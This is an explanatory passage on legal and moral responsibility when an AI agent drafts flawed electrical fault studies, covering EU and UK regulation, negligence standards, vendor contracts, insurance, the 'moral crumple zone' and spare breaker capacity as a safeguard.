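Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills and adds no new licence conditions. A British network company that issues a wrong study answers for it under the same licence and safety law as before, though it might have to explain any departure from the guidance.

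The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses carry duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so companies have to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

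Whether a planning tool counts as a safety component is debatable. Under the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. An agent whose mistake leads to an underrated breaker seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. A connection study does not protect anyone directly, because engineers, purchasers and installers all act between the agent's output and the breaker.

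The narrower reading seems better for an agent that drafts studies offline. It is less convincing for one that calculates relay settings and loads them into relays, because those settings directly control how the protection operates. Even a listed use can fall outside the category if the AI only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A vendor might rely on this exception for an agent that checks whether applications are complete, but it would be a poor argument for one that decides which equipment to include in the fault study.

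### Negligence, contracts and insurance

To recover the cost of the switchgear under US law, the factory usually has to show that someone was negligent. Engineers are judged by the professional standard of care, which is the skill and care that competent engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An engineer who meets this standard can issue a wrong study without being negligent.

A rule of thumb from the American judge Learned Hand helps to separate the cases. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

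B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Courts rarely calculate this for professionals and rely instead on expert witnesses, but the comparison is useful. Suppose it costs $30 of an engineer's time to compare the agent's list of changes with the application. If one study in 500 has an omission that this would reveal, and the average loss is $200,000, then P × L is $400. An engineer who skips the comparison is careless.

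Measuring the impedance of every new transformer, to guard against a false test certificate, might cost $5,000. If one certificate in 10,000 is wrong enough to cause the same loss, P × L is only $20, and nobody would expect the measurement from the engineer who does the study. (All these numbers are invented.)

*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, gives the fullest account of how the engineering industry sees these questions. The institute, which belongs to the trade association of US consulting engineers, interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. It chose them for their experience, so their agreement can't show how common a view is.

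The lawyers and insurers said that a firm becomes liable when it relies on a wrong output without reasonable care, not simply because it used AI. That fits the law of negligence, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. A court would have to decide whether a competent engineer who gave in to automation bias had fallen below the standard of care or had made an ordinary human mistake.

The standard can also change. A few participants expected that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use a particular AI-assisted review. If most utilities come to use tools that automatically list the changes to every network model, a utility that doesn't will have difficulty defending its practice.

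Participants generally advised against recording every interaction with an AI tool. They preferred to document which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected, and why. This is sensible for a chatbot that polishes a paragraph, but when an agent edits a network model, the utility also needs the full log. A note that reads "breakers adequate" would not show when a generator went missing from the model.

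#### Contracts with clients and vendors

The institute found that some public clients now put clauses about AI in their engineering contracts, covering permitted uses, disclosure, approval and confidentiality. Most of the clients it interviewed cared little whether a firm used AI as long as the work was right.

Contracts with software vendors, by contrast, tend to put the risk on the user. A typical license disclaims any promise that the results are correct or fit for a purpose, leaves the user to verify them, and caps the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If the utility pays $80,000 a year for its agent and the fire costs $2 million, a vendor with that cap would owe at most 4% of the loss, even if its software caused the omission. The company that trained the language model is even further removed from the loss. It may have a contract only with the vendor, and it can say with some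 justification that it never claimed its model could do fault studies.

Solver vendors have used similar terms for decades, but a solver's user chooses the inputs. A vendor that sells an agent to work "from application to report" takes over some of those choices, while its license leaves all the consequences with the buyer. A small consultancy probably lacks the bargaining power to ask for better terms. A large utility may have enough to ask for terms such as a higher liability cap for errors in the vendor's own procedures, access to complete logs, and notice before the underlying model changes.

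European law will limit such disclaimers in some cases. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. An electrician burned in the factory might therefore have a claim against the vendor, if the agent counts as defective. The factory could not claim under the directive for its switchgear, because the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

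#### What insurance covers

Professional liability insurance normally covers an engineering firm's negligence up to a limit. Policies commonly exclude promises that go beyond the standard of care, such as a guarantee that a design has no errors. A consultant who signs a client's clause guaranteeing the accuracy of all AI-assisted work may therefore be promising something the insurer will not pay for. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to review both their contracts and their coverage as they use more AI. The review should establish whether the policy has an exclusion for AI and whether the insurer knows that an agent now does work it assumed people were doing.

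Insurance can also affect how carefully firms work. An insurer could ask what share of planted errors a firm's reviewers catch and set the firm's premium accordingly. This would reward good checking years before any breaker failed.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper on automation, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the companies behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation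 that had left them unprepared.

An engineer who signs an agent's studies could easily end up in this position. The vendor has its disclaimer, the model developer has no contract, and the managers who set the pace of work did not sign anything. The engineer's name is on the page. Whether blaming that engineer is fair depends on what they could have found:

| What went wrong | What would have revealed it | Who could most easily have prevented it |
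|---|---|---|
| The agent left out the factory's generator, and the engineer had the application, a list of changes and enough time | Comparing the list with the application | The engineer |
| The same omission, but the tool gave no list of changes and the manager allowed 20 minutes per study | The same comparison, which was not practical | The manager and the vendor |
| A test certificate gives a transformer's impedance as 10%, and the real value is 7% | Measuring the transformer | The manufacturer |

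In the last row, the breakers from the earlier transformer example are rated for 12.5 kA. The fault current appears to be 10.1 kA but is actually 13.4 kA. The agent, the second solver and even the most careful reviewer would all work from the same false certificate.

The breaker error at the factory is hard to classify because it could belong to either of the first two rows. The engineer saw a plausible current of 24.2 kA, in the right unit and below the limit, in one of perhaps dozens of studies that week. But the study left out the new generator, which it was meant to assess, and anyone reading the investigators' report will think that omission obvious. To judge the engineer fairly, the investigators would have to look at the time allowed, the records available and what happened the last time somebody rejected a study.

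A serious argument for still holding the signer fully responsible is that when several parties share responsibility for a check, each may assume that another has done it. The utility trusts the vendor's tests, the vendor tells users in its manual to verify the results, and the consultant takes the fault current from the utility. A single signer who knows that no excuse will be accepted has good reason to ask where the generator is. An engineer who will answer for 40 studies a week also has reason to tell the manager that ten is the limit, which nobody might bother to do if many people shared the blame.

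This argument works for the missing generator, because a careful engineer would have found it, but not for the false certificate, because threatening the engineer can't make that error visible. The threat may also do harm, since engineers could decline to sign, charge more or keep quiet about mistakes they discover later. Punishing people for what they could not have known also makes failures harder to investigate. The engineer who accepted the study is the most useful witness after the fire, but will say as little as possible if they expect to lose their license.

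The two positions are also partly compatible. One engineer can be responsible for the whole study while the vendor is responsible for a change list that omitted a deletion, the applicant for a false data sheet and the manager for an impossible workload. In some US states, courts already let an injured person recover the full loss from any one of several negligent parties, who then divide it among themselves. Licensing boards can't hold all these parties responsible because they have authority over the engineer but usually not over the vendor or an unlicensed manager. Engineers who seal work therefore risk becoming the crumple zone, taking blame for other people's failures, even where a court would divide the damages sensibly.

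When no review can find an error, spare capacity in the equipment protects people better than any rule about blame. In the factory example, the study left out a generator, and the actual fault current was 27.5 kA. The next standard breaker size above 25 kA is 31.5 kA, which would have interrupted that current. In the transformer example, 16 kA breakers would have handled the actual fault current despite the false certificate. A utility could require the next size up whenever the calculated fault current is within, say, 10% of a breaker's limit. The factory would pay somewhat more for its switchgear, and in most cases the extra capacity would never be needed.
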